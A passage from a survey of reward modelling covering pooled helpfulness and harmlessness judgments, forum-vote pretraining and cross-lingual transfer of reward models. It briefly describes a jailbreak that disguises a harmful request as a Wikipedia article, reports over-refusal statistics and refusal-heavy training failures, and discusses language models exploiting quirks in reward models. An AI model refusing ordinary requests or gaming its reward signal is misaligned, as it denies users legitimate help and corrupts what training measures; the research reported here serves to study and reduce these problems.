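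Early in the project, many of the language models that Bai and colleagues trained against pooled reward models also gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. A reply like "I can't answer that" is probably enough to score very well on a red-teaming prompt, and a model can learn when to use it just by learning to spot harmful requests. Giving a helpful answer is harder to learn. During training, the harmlessness scores rose to the top of the range found in the human comparisons, while the helpfulness scores still had room to rise.

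The way workers collected the harmlessness data made this worse. Because red-teamers always picked the more harmful response, their conversations grew steadily more harmful, and the reward model's training data rarely included a good answer to a bad request after the first turn. Such an answer might explain why the request is harmful and try to talk the user out of it, which Bai and colleagues call "hostage negotiation". They partly solved the problem by using more helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning. For future data collection, they recommended having workers pick the best response, although this needs clear instructions because some workers in early trials were confused when asked to provoke harm and then choose the least harmful response.

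Pooling doesn't always involve a trade-off. Bai and colleagues also mixed their data with the Reddit summary comparisons of Stiennon and colleagues, rewritten as conversations in which a user asks for a summary. Large reward models trained on the mixture did as well on each task as models trained on that task alone. A good summary is also a helpful response to someone who asked for one, so the two criteria are unlikely to conflict. This test doesn't show whether assistant judgments could replace summary judgments, since the mixture contained both.

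Bai and colleagues used their human preference judgments about conversations to train models that they had already fine-tuned on Python code, although the judgments involved very little code. The larger models got better at writing functions that work, while the smaller ones got worse. The gains were modest, and prompting the largest code model with a few examples of helpful conversations worked slightly better than this training.

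### How one score combines two criteria

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects a judge's choice but isn't part of the reward model's input. In the pooled assistant data, the hidden context is the question the worker was answering. The judge's identity can also be hidden context if different groups of people want different things.

They proved that when hidden context is present, ordinary preference learning ranks responses by their Borda count, a measure from an eighteenth-century voting rule. The Borda count of response $a$ is the average share of judgments that prefer it to each of the other responses:

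$$B(a)=\operatorname*{average}_{b\neq a}\,P(a\succ b).$$

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. When the Bradley-Terry loss is at its minimum, its slope with respect to every score is zero. Working out that slope for $r(a)$ gives

$$\operatorname*{average}_{b\neq a}\,\sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big)=B(a).$$

The left side is the average win rate that the scores predict for $a$, and the right side is its average win rate in the data. Raising a response's score always raises its predicted win rate, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. The result assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn evenly from a fixed pool of responses, and a reward model that can assign any score to any response.

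The earlier request about the stop sign could have three responses: the article, a bare refusal, and a refusal that explains the danger to drivers. Suppose 60% of the judgments concern helpfulness and rank the article first, the explained refusal second and the bare refusal last. The other 40% concern harmlessness and rank the explained refusal first, the bare refusal second and the article last.

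| Response | Preferred to the article | Preferred to the explained refusal | Preferred to the bare refusal | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Explained refusal | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Bare refusal | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss gives the explained refusal the highest score, 0.31 points above the article's. These scores predict that judges would choose the explained refusal over the article 58% of the time, but judges actually choose it 40% of the time.

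The result also depends on which other responses are in the pool. Without the bare refusal, the article beats the explained refusal by 60% to 40%, even though no judge has changed their mind. Without the explained refusal, the article beats the bare refusal by the same margin. This is one reason it matters that red-teaming conversations contained so few good refusals. Halpern and colleagues point out that near-copies can change the ranking too, and language models often produce the same answer in many wordings. If the pool contained three extra copies of the article, and judges were evenly split between copies, the article would have a Borda count of 54% and the explained refusal 52%.

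Pooling is safer where the criteria agree. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) uses the Borda result to analyse pairs that every hidden criterion ranks the same way. The reward model keeps the order of such pairs. In this example, it scores the explained refusal above the bare one.

The Borda count reflects how often judges prefer a response, but not how much the choice matters. In an example from *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025), the option with the greatest total benefit gets three Borda points and loses to one with four, because it doesn't come first for any individual query. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method using only comparisons can always recover the ranking by average benefit.

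In the stop-sign example, the reward model cannot infer which criterion a judgment used. In the real collections, the request itself was a strong clue to the criterion, because harmful requests came mainly from red-teamers. Some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful responses out of a language model, weaken that clue by making a harmful request look ordinary, as the request for a Wikipedia article about cutting down a stop sign does.

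### Predicting a range of scores

To make reward models less vulnerable to jailbreaks, Siththaranjan and colleagues had them predict a distribution of possible scores for each response. In one version the distribution is normal, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, and the chance that $a$ beats $b$ is

$$P(a\succ b)=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2+s_b^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Training can account for conflicting judgments about similar responses by giving those responses a larger $s$. A second version, called categorical, assigns a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores.

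The developer can then rank responses by a pessimistic estimate instead of the mean. Siththaranjan and colleagues used the first percentile, which for a normal distribution is $\mu-2.33s$. Suppose the article about stop signs has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the refusal has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The article has the higher mean, but its first percentile is −1.33, compared with −0.20 for the refusal, so the refusal ranks higher.

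The researchers tested this on pairs of safe and harmful responses to jailbreak prompts. They also measured accuracy on ordinary helpfulness pairs.

| Training data and scoring | Harmful response preferred | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only, ordinary score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only, ordinary score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, ordinary score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, normal distribution, mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
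| Both, normal distribution, first percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Both, categorical distribution, mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, categorical distribution, first percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a distribution helped only when responses were ranked pessimistically. With the categorical version, pessimistic ranking nearly halved the failure rate, from 25.1% to 13.4%, while helpfulness accuracy was two points lower than with ordinary pooling. When responses were ranked by their means, both versions preferred the harmful response more often than the ordinary pooled model did. Pessimistic ranking lowers the score of any response that judges disagree about, including good answers to sensitive questions, and neither measure in the table shows how often good answers were marked down.

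The distributions can also show that a collection mixes several criteria. Siththaranjan and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in scores came from differences between responses rather than from the spread predicted for each response. With normal distributions, this share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined. A developer who has inherited a collection with no record of what the judges were asked could treat a low share as a sign that it mixes criteria.

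### Learning the criteria separately

A developer who knows which criterion each judgment used can train a separate model for each one. In Tanwar and Atanasova's results, the pooled model got only 62% of the harmlessness test items right among those that at least one single-criterion model got right, and 57% for helpfulness. These figures overstate how much separate models would help, because when two models make opposite choices, one of them is always right. The developer would still need to decide which model to trust on each prompt, or how to combine them.

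Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, combine the criteria by adding and subtracting the weights of language models. Starting from one fine-tuned model, they use DPO to train four versions: one on helpfulness judgments, one on the same judgments with the labels swapped, and two more in the same way for harmlessness. Subtracting the weights of the swapped version from those of the normal one gives a preference vector for each criterion. The final model is

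$$\theta=\theta_{\text{base}}+\eta_1\,(\theta_{\text{helpful}}-\theta_{\text{unhelpful}})+\eta_2\,(\theta_{\text{harmless}}-\theta_{\text{harmful}}).$$

The developer can change the balance in seconds, without further training, by adjusting $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$. Both were 1 in the main experiments.

Liang and colleagues compared this method with four others on Llama-3.1-8B. Reward Soup trains a separate language model for each criterion with PPO and averages the models' weights. Safe-RLHF trains one language model with two reward models, maximizing helpfulness while limiting harm. BFPO combines both criteria into one ranking and trains on it with a variant of DPO. DPO-safe-first, a simple baseline, uses the helpfulness judgment for a pair when both responses are safe and the harmlessness judgment otherwise. GPT-4o rated the responses, and the researchers also measured how often each model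 refused harmless factual questions.

| Method | Helpfulness rating | Harmlessness rating | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference vectors | 6.09 | 8.04 | 10.1% |
| Reward Soup | 5.81 | 8.60 | 18.9% |
| Safe-RLHF | 5.94 | 8.44 | 21.2% |
| BFPO | 5.42 | 5.94 | 6.5% |
| DPO-safe-first | 5.60 | 6.53 | 6.7% |

Human participants also ranked responses to a small sample of 100 questions from every method except DPO-safe-first. The preference-vector model had the highest win rate on helpfulness (77.5%), followed by BFPO (52.3%). On harmlessness, it won 52.2% of its comparisons, behind Reward Soup (58.6%) and Safe-RLHF (55.0%).

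The low refusal rate probably comes more from DPO than from learning the criteria separately. When Liang and colleagues built preference vectors with PPO instead, the model refused 69.8% of the harmless questions. Reward Soup also learns the criteria separately, and its model refused almost twice as many harmless questions as the model built with DPO vectors. The judgments in this experiment came from a different collection, PKU-SafeRLHF, so the numbers may not hold for Bai and colleagues' data. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that improvements on one harmlessness dataset sometimes fail to carry over to another.

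Adding more criteria brought back some of the conflict. On the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, Liang and colleagues added vectors for honesty and for supportive responses in counselling. The combined model scored higher than the starting model on all four criteria, but it scored lower than the model with only the first two vectors on helpfulness (1.01 versus 1.39) and harmlessness (2.67 versus 3.59).

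## From forum votes to AI assistants

In most cases so far, research teams recruited people to compare responses. Visitors to question-and-answer sites make similar judgments for free when they vote on answers, and developers can turn those votes into millions of preference pairs. Karouzos and colleagues used such votes in their test on engineering and cooking answers, where training helped little. Much larger collections of votes have worked better, mainly as a first stage of training for reward models.

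### How votes become preference pairs

A forum question serves as the prompt, two of its answers as the responses, and the answer with more votes as the chosen response. In *WorldPM*, a project of Alibaba's Qwen team, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) counted an answer's votes as upvotes minus downvotes, plus one if the asker accepted it. In one of their pairs, a beginner asks where a front-end web developer can find freelance work. An answer that advises learning some server-side programming has 11 votes and one that advises building a portfolio has 8, so the first is the chosen response.

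Earlier answers have had more time to collect votes. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), with 385,000 pairs from 18 Reddit forums, therefore counts a comment as preferred only if it was posted later than the other and still scored higher, as *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) explains. Other methods exclude close votes. *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering* (2023) used only questions on which some answer had at least 30% more upvotes than another. Excluding close votes may not matter much. When Wang and colleagues trained separate reward models on narrow and wide vote margins, the results were similar on most benchmarks, although training on pairs with a margin of one or two votes gave a score about five points lower on one of them.

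A paid judge reads both responses and has to choose one, whereas a forum voter may have read only one answer and can vote for both or neither. *The myopia of crowds*, an analysis of five years of activity in 250 Stack Exchange communities, found that votes depended on an answer's position on the page and its share of the words in all the answers. The dependence grew with the number of answers, which suggests that position and length were not just signs of quality. People were also more likely to vote for an answer after the asker had accepted it than before. Length matters in Reddit votes too, but *Data Checklist* (2024) found that it accounts for only part of what a model can learn from SHP.

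Votes also have advantages, since the asker may have tried the accepted answer and voters on a specialist board often know the subject better than a paid judge would. But the voters' standards can be hard to write down. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared votes with the decisions of gatekeepers, such as patent examiners, and of experts who pick the best work from a pool. Explicit criteria captured less of the shared preference in community votes than in the experts' selections.

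### Preference model pretraining

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) introduced preference model pretraining, an extra stage that trains a reward model on data such as forum votes before it is trained on human judgments for the target task. This stage used 5.8 million pairs from Stack Exchange, 1.1 million from Reddit, and 1.4 million from Wikipedia edits that other editors had reverted.

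Each Stack Exchange answer was scored by $\log_2(1+\text{upvotes})$, rounded to a whole number, plus one point if the asker had accepted it. Answers with 8 and 11 votes score 3 and 4, but answers with 14 and 16 votes both score 4, so they don't form a pair. Under this rule, acceptance is worth about as much as doubling the votes, whereas in WorldPM it makes almost no difference to an answer that already has a hundred votes.

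The extra stage raised accuracy when only 500 or 5,000 pairs were available for the target task. In that stage, training the model to label answers as good or bad worked better than training it to rank them, by about 5% with 500 target pairs and 2% with 5,000. This is probably because ranking also trains the model on the forum's order among good answers, which another task may not share. A synthetic "unscrambling" test showed that pretraining can hurt when the model has to undo an order it learned earlier.

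Preference training alone also transferred poorly. Askell and colleagues got better results by training the model to predict the text of the better answer at the same time. WorldPM later transferred well with only the Bradley-Terry loss, so predicting the text may matter less with larger models and more data.

### Comparing three forums

For each of three forums, Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on 800,000 pairs, always starting from the same 7-billion-parameter language model. They compared these models with ArmoRM, an existing open reward model, on five benchmarks. PPE-Human consists of votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers, while PPE-Objective pairs correct answers with incorrect ones. The other three benchmarks cover a mix of chat, reasoning and safety. Guessing would score 50% on all five.

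| Benchmark | Stack Exchange | Stack Exchange, mathematics board only | Reddit | Quora | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE-Human | 62.8 | 62.9 | 55.1 | 60.2 | 60.2 |
| PPE-Objective | 62.1 | 62.0 | 59.4 | 57.7 | 64.3 |
| RMB | 76.7 | 75.0 | 59.5 | 66.1 | 72.3 |
| RewardBench | 84.4 | 83.3 | 77.0 | 69.0 | 89.8 |
| RM-Bench | 72.5 | 75.0 | 60.7 | 60.9 | 75.4 |

Stack Exchange did best of the three forums on every benchmark and beat ArmoRM on two, although none of its answers came from an AI assistant. More surprisingly, votes on mathematics alone did about as well as votes from the whole site. Votes from Stack Overflow, the programming board, gave similar results, as did votes from the remaining boards combined.

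Changing the subject within Stack Exchange moved no score by more than 2.7 points, but changing the forum moved scores by 4 to 17 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that human preferences don't depend on the subject, but these results suggest only that the subject matters less than the forum. Stack Exchange has strict moderation and a shared idea of what an answer is for. Whether the subject is topology or databases, a good answer there has to be relevant, correct and clear, and so does an assistant's answer. The language model had probably learned to recognize these traits in many subjects before it saw any votes, so the votes only had to teach it which traits to reward.

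Label quality may explain much of Quora's poor result. Wang and colleagues removed the Quora pairs in which a stronger reward model preferred the rejected answer. Training on the rest raised accuracy from 66.1% to 76.1% on RMB and from 69.0% to 85.4% on RewardBench, about the same as Stack Exchange. But the filter also passes on the stronger model's preferences. Training on the forum pairs that the filter had discarded produced reversed transfer, with 16% to 20% accuracy on RewardBench. That doesn't prove the voters were wrong, since the filter had selected those pairs for contradicting a model that does well on the benchmark.

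Another test measured how well each reward model predicted the judgments in the other collections, including HelpSteer2, a small set of comparisons by trained annotators. Of the three forums, Stack Exchange produced the reward model that generalized best.

### Scaling to 15 million pairs

Wang and colleagues then collected about 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange and trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters, using each pair once. They tracked the Bradley-Terry loss on test sets from outside the forum.

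| Type of test | 1.5B | 7B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting flawed answers | Steady improvement | Steady improvement | Steady improvement |
| Choosing the correct answer | No improvement on any of six test sets | Slight improvement on two, worse on some harder ones | Steady improvement on all six |
| Matching subjective preferences | No improvement with more data | No improvement with more data | No improvement with more data |

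The flawed answers contained planted factual errors, went off topic, or looked polished but didn't follow the instructions. The loss on them fell as a power law, so each doubling of the data cut it by roughly the same proportion. For questions with a correct answer, in subjects such as mathematics, programming and science, a reward model has to be capable enough to tell which answer is right. Training on votes can make it favor correct answers, but a small model often can't identify them.

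The 72B model's training loss fell suddenly after about 12.6 million pairs. Wang and colleagues call this a "moment of epiphany". They suggest the model had found a more general way to represent preferences, but a single drop in one training run is weak evidence for that.

Tanwar and Atanasova's helpfulness models, discussed in the previous section, almost never preferred a refusal of a dangerous request, but the 7B and 72B forum models exceeded 90% accuracy on RewardBench's safety tests. Forum voters seldom have to choose between an answer and a refusal, so their votes may not teach a model that complying is always better. However, the forum models got worse late in training at accepting harmless requests that sound dangerous.

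### Do the subjective tests reward style?

The three subjective test sets were Chatbot Arena votes, HelpSteer2, and GPT-4's helpfulness judgments for RMB. Wang and colleagues suspected that these judges favored long, heavily formatted answers, while training on more votes was making the reward model's scores depend less on style.

Accuracy on held-out forum pairs gave good evidence for the change in the reward model. The model reached 82% accuracy very early on pairs where the preferred answer was longer, and stayed there. On pairs where the preferred answer was shorter, accuracy started at 57% and rose throughout training. The model first learned to choose the longer answer, then gradually learned from the pairs that contradicted this shortcut.

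To remove the effect of style from the tests, Wang and colleagues predicted each judge's choice from

$$R=\alpha D+\beta^{\top}Z,$$

where $D$ is the difference between the two answers' scores and $Z$ records their differences in length, lists, headers and bold text. They fitted $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to the judgments in the test set. If those judges liked bold text, $\beta$ could supply that preference, and the reward model would lose nothing by not sharing it.

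This correction helped on the Arena votes and GPT-4's judgments, and it helped more as training went on. On the Arena votes, it also revealed an advantage for the 72B model over the 7B model. Other evidence confirms that arena voters reward formatting. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analysed 137,113 comparisons from a French chatbot arena. After adjustment for which models wrote the answers and for other formatting, a one-standard-deviation lead in bold text was associated with 19% higher odds of winning, compared with 9% for headers and 7% for lists.

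As training continued, the 7B and 72B models picked shorter responses when choosing the best of 256. The 72B model's picks did best on AlpacaEval, whose AI judge tends to favour long answers, after only 0.6 million training pairs. On Arena-Hard, whose judge is told to value concise answers, its picks kept improving until about 10 million pairs.

Even so, style can't explain the whole result. Subjective scores still did not improve with more data after correcting for style, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that why this happens is an open question. Their explanation fits HelpSteer2 especially poorly, because its results also showed no trend and the correction barely changed them.

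Disagreement among judges could also hide a trend. *SlopBench* (2026) cites a study by Garbacea and colleagues of 115 arena voters, whose individual chatbot rankings had an average correlation of only 0.04 with the overall ranking. The correlation was 0.43 under a different rating method, so the lower figure may partly reflect the difficulty of ranking chatbots from one person's votes. Some judges also make mistakes. In one Arena example, the user asked whether $a+c$ must divide $b+d$ whenever $a$ divides $b$ and $c$ divides $d$. The voter chose a false proof over a correct counterexample (2 divides 4 and 3 divides 9, but 5 does not divide 13), while the forum-trained reward model preferred the counterexample.

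The 7B forum model scored about 63% on PPE-Human after training on 800,000 forum pairs. A 72B model trained on a large collection of assistant preferences reached about 68% without forum data, so noise alone doesn't explain why the forum model scored no higher. The Arena judgments therefore contain a pattern that the forum model didn't learn from the votes. This pattern may involve tone or other qualities that the correction for length and formatting doesn't account for.

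### Fine-tuning on new judgments

Wang and colleagues then continued training the forum-trained models on three collections of preferences about assistants: HelpSteer2 (about 7,000 pairs), UltraFeedback (about 100,000) and RLHFlow (about 800,000). Wang and colleagues describe all three as human preference data, though UltraFeedback's labels come from an AI judge. The table shows how many percentage points training on forum votes first added to the 72B model's accuracy, averaged over the tests of each type and corrected for style.

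| Type of test | 7,000 new pairs | 100,000 new pairs | 800,000 new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the correct answer | +5.2 | +3.3 | +0.8 |
| Spotting flawed answers | +3.4 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| Subjective preferences | +1.2 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| Safety | +0.9 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The gains were largest with the fewest new pairs. Some of the paper's gains look bigger because they are given relative to the starting score. For example, a rise from 70.5% to 78.8% on a programming test appears as a gain of 11.7%.

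When there are few new pairs, a reward model can learn much of how to recognize a good answer from forum votes, and it needs the new pairs mainly to learn what these particular judges want. With 800,000 new pairs, it can learn both from the new data. Suppose that the model's error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of new pairs, and that the forum votes are as useful as 20,000 new pairs. Adding the votes to 7,000 new pairs would roughly halve the error, but adding them to 800,000 would reduce it by only about 1%.

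A small collection also has fewer examples that contradict a shortcut, such as judging answers by their style. On OffsetBias, a test with polished but wrong answers, the 7B model trained only on HelpSteer2 scored 63.8%, and starting from the forum model raised this to 82.4%. After correction for style, the scores were 78.9% and 86.6%. More than half of the original gain therefore came from relying less on style, as the forum model had learned to do from millions of votes.

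The forum stage also helped when Wang and colleagues used reward models to train a language model. They took two 72B reward models, only one of which they had already trained on forum votes, and trained both on the Qwen team's own preference data. They then used each to train QwQ-32B with GRPO. On an internal programming test, QwQ-32B scored 64.5 with the forum-trained reward model and 56.6 with the other. On open-ended questions, it scored 71.4 and 70.3, respectively.

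### Using votes to train the assistant directly

Votes worked much less well when Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues used them to train language models without a reward model in *Human or Synthetic?* (2026). They fine-tuned three models on the preferred Reddit comments in SHP, then ran DPO on the pairs. An AI judge compared the models' answers with the preferred responses in Bai and colleagues' helpfulness data. All three models showed negative transfer, doing worse than before this training.

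Restricting the topics and filtering by vote score did not fix this, so Banerjee and colleagues suspect that the problem is the votes, which also reward humour, visibility and fitting in with the community. That agrees with WorldPM's finding that the forum matters more than the subject. But the training also taught the models to write like Reddit commenters, which may have counted against them when the judge compared them with an assistant. A reward model doesn't learn to write this way, and Wang and colleagues' Reddit reward model scored 77% on RewardBench. This suggests that Reddit votes contain useful information even if Reddit comments are poor examples for an assistant to imitate.

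Adding more preference pairs isn't always enough to improve a reward model. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports training reward models on almost all the popular public preference collections, separately and together, and none did as well as one trained on a carefully selected mixture.

More recent projects have looked for cheap training signals closer to the target task. *WildReward* (2026) uses feedback that people give while talking to chatbots, so the responses already come from assistants. Its reward models matched or beat conventional ones without any annotated preference pairs. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Fan et al., 2026), which extends to images, uses no human judgments. It takes a passage from the web and treats its real continuation as the chosen response and a continuation from another passage as the rejected one. A reward model can learn from such pairs whether a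 response fits its prompt, so it may not need forum votes to learn that.

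## From English to other languages

Reward models are trained mostly on English judgments, although the assistants they help train have users all over the world. Speakers of other languages may want different things from a response. A reward model trained on English judgments may handle Korean too poorly to distinguish good answers from bad ones, which more Korean text in pretraining could fix. Even if it handles Korean well, it may score an answer higher because English speakers would like it, when Korean speakers would not. Fixing that requires judgments from Korean speakers.

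### Swapping reward models between languages

In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) trained a separate reward model for each of several languages and used each one to improve language models in all the others. For summarization, they used people's ratings of individual summaries as good or bad, in English, German, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese. For dialogue, they used pairwise judgments in English, Spanish and Russian. The language models had already gone through supervised fine-tuning in the target language, so only the preference judgments came from another language.

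The researchers used the reward models with PPO and best-of-n with 64 samples. Fluent speakers of English or Spanish then compared the resulting summaries with those of the fine-tuned model. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which they preferred the new summaries, so 50 would mean no improvement.

| Language of the reward model | English, best-of-n | English, PPO | Spanish, best-of-n | Spanish, PPO |
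|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 60.9 | 61.4 | 67.4 | 65.9 |
| Spanish | 62.6 | 58.7 | 69.0 | 62.7 |
| German | 61.0 | 64.4 | 64.0 | 64.2 |
| Russian | 51.9 | 61.9 | 63.4 | 60.6 |
| Turkish | 61.8 | 63.3 | 66.3 | 64.9 |
| Vietnamese | 52.3 | 66.2 | 61.2 | 64.7 |

Every reward model trained on another language improved the summaries, although two barely improved the English ones with best-of-n. The human evaluation of dialogue covered only best-of-n because PPO had worked poorly on that data. On English conversations, the Spanish reward model reached 71.4%, compared with 67.6% for the English one. On Spanish conversations, it reached 56.4%, compared with 52.0% for the English one.

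In 11 of the 20 foreign pairings in the table, the foreign reward model did better than the native one. The human evidence is weak because each figure comes from about 250 comparisons for PPO and 100 for best-of-n, which gives standard errors of roughly three and five points, and the largest lead over a native reward model is 4.8 points. Language model judges could make many more comparisons. With best-of-n and Google's PaLM-2-L as the judge, the foreign reward model did better in 17 of 30 pairings, and the English one outperformed the native one in all five other languages, by 4 to 7 points.

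A developer could instead translate the source judgments and train a new reward model on them in the target language. Again with best-of-n and PaLM-2-L, this gave an average win rate of 57.5% over the 30 pairings, compared with 58.8% for direct reuse. The difference is small, but direct reuse also takes less work because one reward model works for every target language.

### Why a foreign reward model might win

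Wu and colleagues suggest that a native reward model is easier to exploit. If good summaries in the Turkish data happen to contain certain words, a Turkish reward model may learn to reward those words, and a Turkish language model can then raise its score just by using them. A German reward model may have similar quirks, but for German words that a Turkish language model almost never writes.

The researchers offer three pieces of evidence, none of them strong. First, they tried to predict each reward model's scores from only the words in a summary. This explained 65% of the variation when reward models scored their own language and 63% when they scored another, a very small difference. Second, translated judgments did slightly worse than direct reuse, as the theory predicts, because translation moves the quirks into the target language. But translation also introduces errors, as the researchers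 acknowledge. Third, foreign reward models beat native ones less often when the target-language reward model was the judge. That would happen even without word-level quirks, because the native method had maximized that same judge's scores.

If reward models had a general handicap in their own language, the six native pairings in the full results should have a lower average win rate than the 30 foreign ones. With best-of-n and PaLM-2-L as the judge, the averages are 58.7% for native pairings and 58.8% for foreign ones. With GPT-4 as the judge, they are 58.6% and 58.4% for best-of-n, and 59.0% and 58.4% for PPO. Each language counts equally as a source and as a target in both averages, so a strong reward model or an easy target language cannot hide a handicap.

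Still, native reward models agreed with held-out human ratings 70.2% of the time on average, compared with 66.7% for foreign ones. The extra accuracy brought no clear benefit, possibly because of exploitable quirks. Another possible reason is that a reward model's accuracy poorly predicts the trained model's quality even within one language, as Wen and colleagues and Shang and colleagues found.

The English reward model may have succeeded simply because it is a better reward model. It learned from about 14,000 ratings, while no other language had more than 9,000, and it also did better than the other five on English summaries. The dialogue data shows the same effect more clearly. On Russian pairs, a reward model trained on 22,000 English pairs was 76.3% accurate, one trained on 2,600 Russian pairs was 64.4% accurate, and a rule based only on length was 71.1% accurate.

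Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, used the same amount of preference data in each language. They machine-translated 86,000 English preference pairs into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese, then trained reward models on each version. On tests in those four languages, the English-trained reward models scored 2.6 to 6.0 points higher on average than those trained in the target language. A language model exploiting flaws in the reward models cannot explain this result, because none was optimized against them.

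Hong and colleagues think that English training preserves more of what the base model knows about other languages. They gave the reward models the same passages in five languages and measured how similar the internal representations of the five versions were. English training left these representations closest to the base model's, while Korean training made them most similar across languages. But the target-language reward models were also trained on machine translations, and errors in those could have hurt them too. The advantage of English was largest on reasoning questions in Chinese (17 to 27 points), a category that includes a lot of programming.

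English training did not help everywhere. On Chinese chat, the English reward models scored 11 to 14 points lower than the Chinese ones, and the version built on Llama was only 54.7% accurate. The Chinese average looks good despite this because the gain on reasoning was so large.

### Predicting which languages will transfer

Wu and colleagues looked for a rule that would let developers choose a source language before running an experiment, but didn't find one. They could not correctly rank source languages by the amount of pretraining text, the number of fine-tuning examples, or the number of ratings, and knowing which languages were related didn't help either. For example, when human evaluators judged English summaries from models trained with PPO, the Vietnamese reward model did best.

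The researchers also tested, for each of 123 features of grammar and sound in a database of the world's languages, whether transfer worked better between languages that shared the feature. Four features passed the usual significance test, fewer than the six expected by chance, and none passed after correction for the number of tests. Russian, the only one of the six languages not written in the Latin alphabet, was generally a poor source, but the reward model trained on Russian also did poorly on Russian itself.

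Even a reward model's accuracy on the target language was a poor predictor of the quality of the resulting summaries. For each target, the researchers ranked the source languages by accuracy and by summary quality. The average correlation between the two rankings (Kendall's tau) was about 0.1, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical rankings.

They did find that a good source for one target language is usually good for others, especially with best-of-n. A developer can therefore test a reward model on languages that have judgments and hope that its success extends to one that has none. This applies only if the training method stays the same. When GPT-4 was the judge, the Vietnamese reward model was the best source for five of the six languages with PPO, but one of the worst with best-of-n. Its win rate on German summaries was 60.5% with PPO and 45.2% with best-of-n.

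Preference judgments transferred across languages better than example summaries did, as they had between Reddit and news in Stiennon and colleagues' experiments. With best-of-n and the English reward model, the win rate on Turkish was 67.2% when the language model was trained on Turkish summaries, but 47.1% when it was trained on English summaries translated into Turkish. Differences in style and subject between the two datasets probably caused most of the drop, since training on Turkish summaries translated into English and back still gave 61.7%.

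### Benchmarks in translation

*M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) tested reward models in 23 languages. It used Google Translate to translate about 2,900 preference pairs from RewardBench, an English benchmark. The correct response in every language is therefore the one that was correct in English, so M-RewardBench mainly measures whether a reward model can apply the same standard in another language.

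Every model tested was less accurate in other languages than in English. Accuracy fell by about 3% on average for general language models asked to act as judges, and by more than 8% for conventional reward models and models trained with DPO. The reward models did best on Portuguese and worst on Arabic. Part of the drop came from the translations, since replacing a weaker translation system with Google Translate raised accuracy by 1% to 3%.

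Newer models have almost closed this gap. The best model in 2024, GPT-4 Turbo, averaged 83.5% across the 23 languages. Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026), in *CROCO*, report 88.2% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which has a multilingual base model but was trained only on English preferences. Another recent reward model, Nemotron-Multilingual-49B, scores 89.0% on the translated benchmark and 89.6% on the English original, according to *mR3* (2025). It scores only 76.3% on MM-Eval, another multilingual benchmark, and 68.4% on IndoPref, a collection of Indonesian preferences. These tests use different questions, so local preferences, harder pairs and more disagreement among judges could all contribute to the lower scores.

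High accuracy in each language doesn't make scores comparable between languages. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, gave four reward models and four language-model judges the same responses in 23 languages. Responses in languages with less text on the web received higher scores. For the reward models, the rank correlation between the amount of web text and the score was −0.81. One Skywork reward model had a pairwise accuracy of 93% on English safety questions and 87% on Ukrainian ones, but with the same cut-off score for both languages, it accepted 23% of the English responses and 67% of the Ukrainian ones.

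For example, one user asked why free speech leads to hate speech. The reward model correctly preferred the response that challenged this premise in both English and Ukrainian, but it scored the worse response −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian. A safety filter that used the same cut-off for both languages would have blocked the English version and passed the Ukrainian one. Reusing a cut-off across languages is therefore as risky as reusing it across tasks.

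### Languages the reward model barely knows

The languages tested by Wu and colleagues and by Hong and colleagues all have plenty of text online. In *RELIC*, Ghosal, Singh and colleagues (2025) tested reward models on four Indian languages with much less online text: Bodo, Santali, Manipuri and Odia. They translated three English preference collections, including Bai and colleagues' data, and had people check the translations.

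Accuracy without examples in the prompt was often close to 50%. When a user asked how to hotwire a car, a reward model scored the safe response higher in English and Hindi but the unsafe one higher in Bodo. The table gives accuracy in percent for an 8-billion-parameter reward model on PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of safety judgments. RELIC is the researchers' method for choosing which examples to put in the prompt.

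| Language | No examples | Random examples | Examples chosen by RELIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodo | 54.3 | 55.4 | 64.3 |
| Santali | 43.8 | 45.9 | 67.9 |
| Manipuri | 47.9 | 45.4 | 62.8 |
| Odia | 62.5 | 56.5 | 77.7 |

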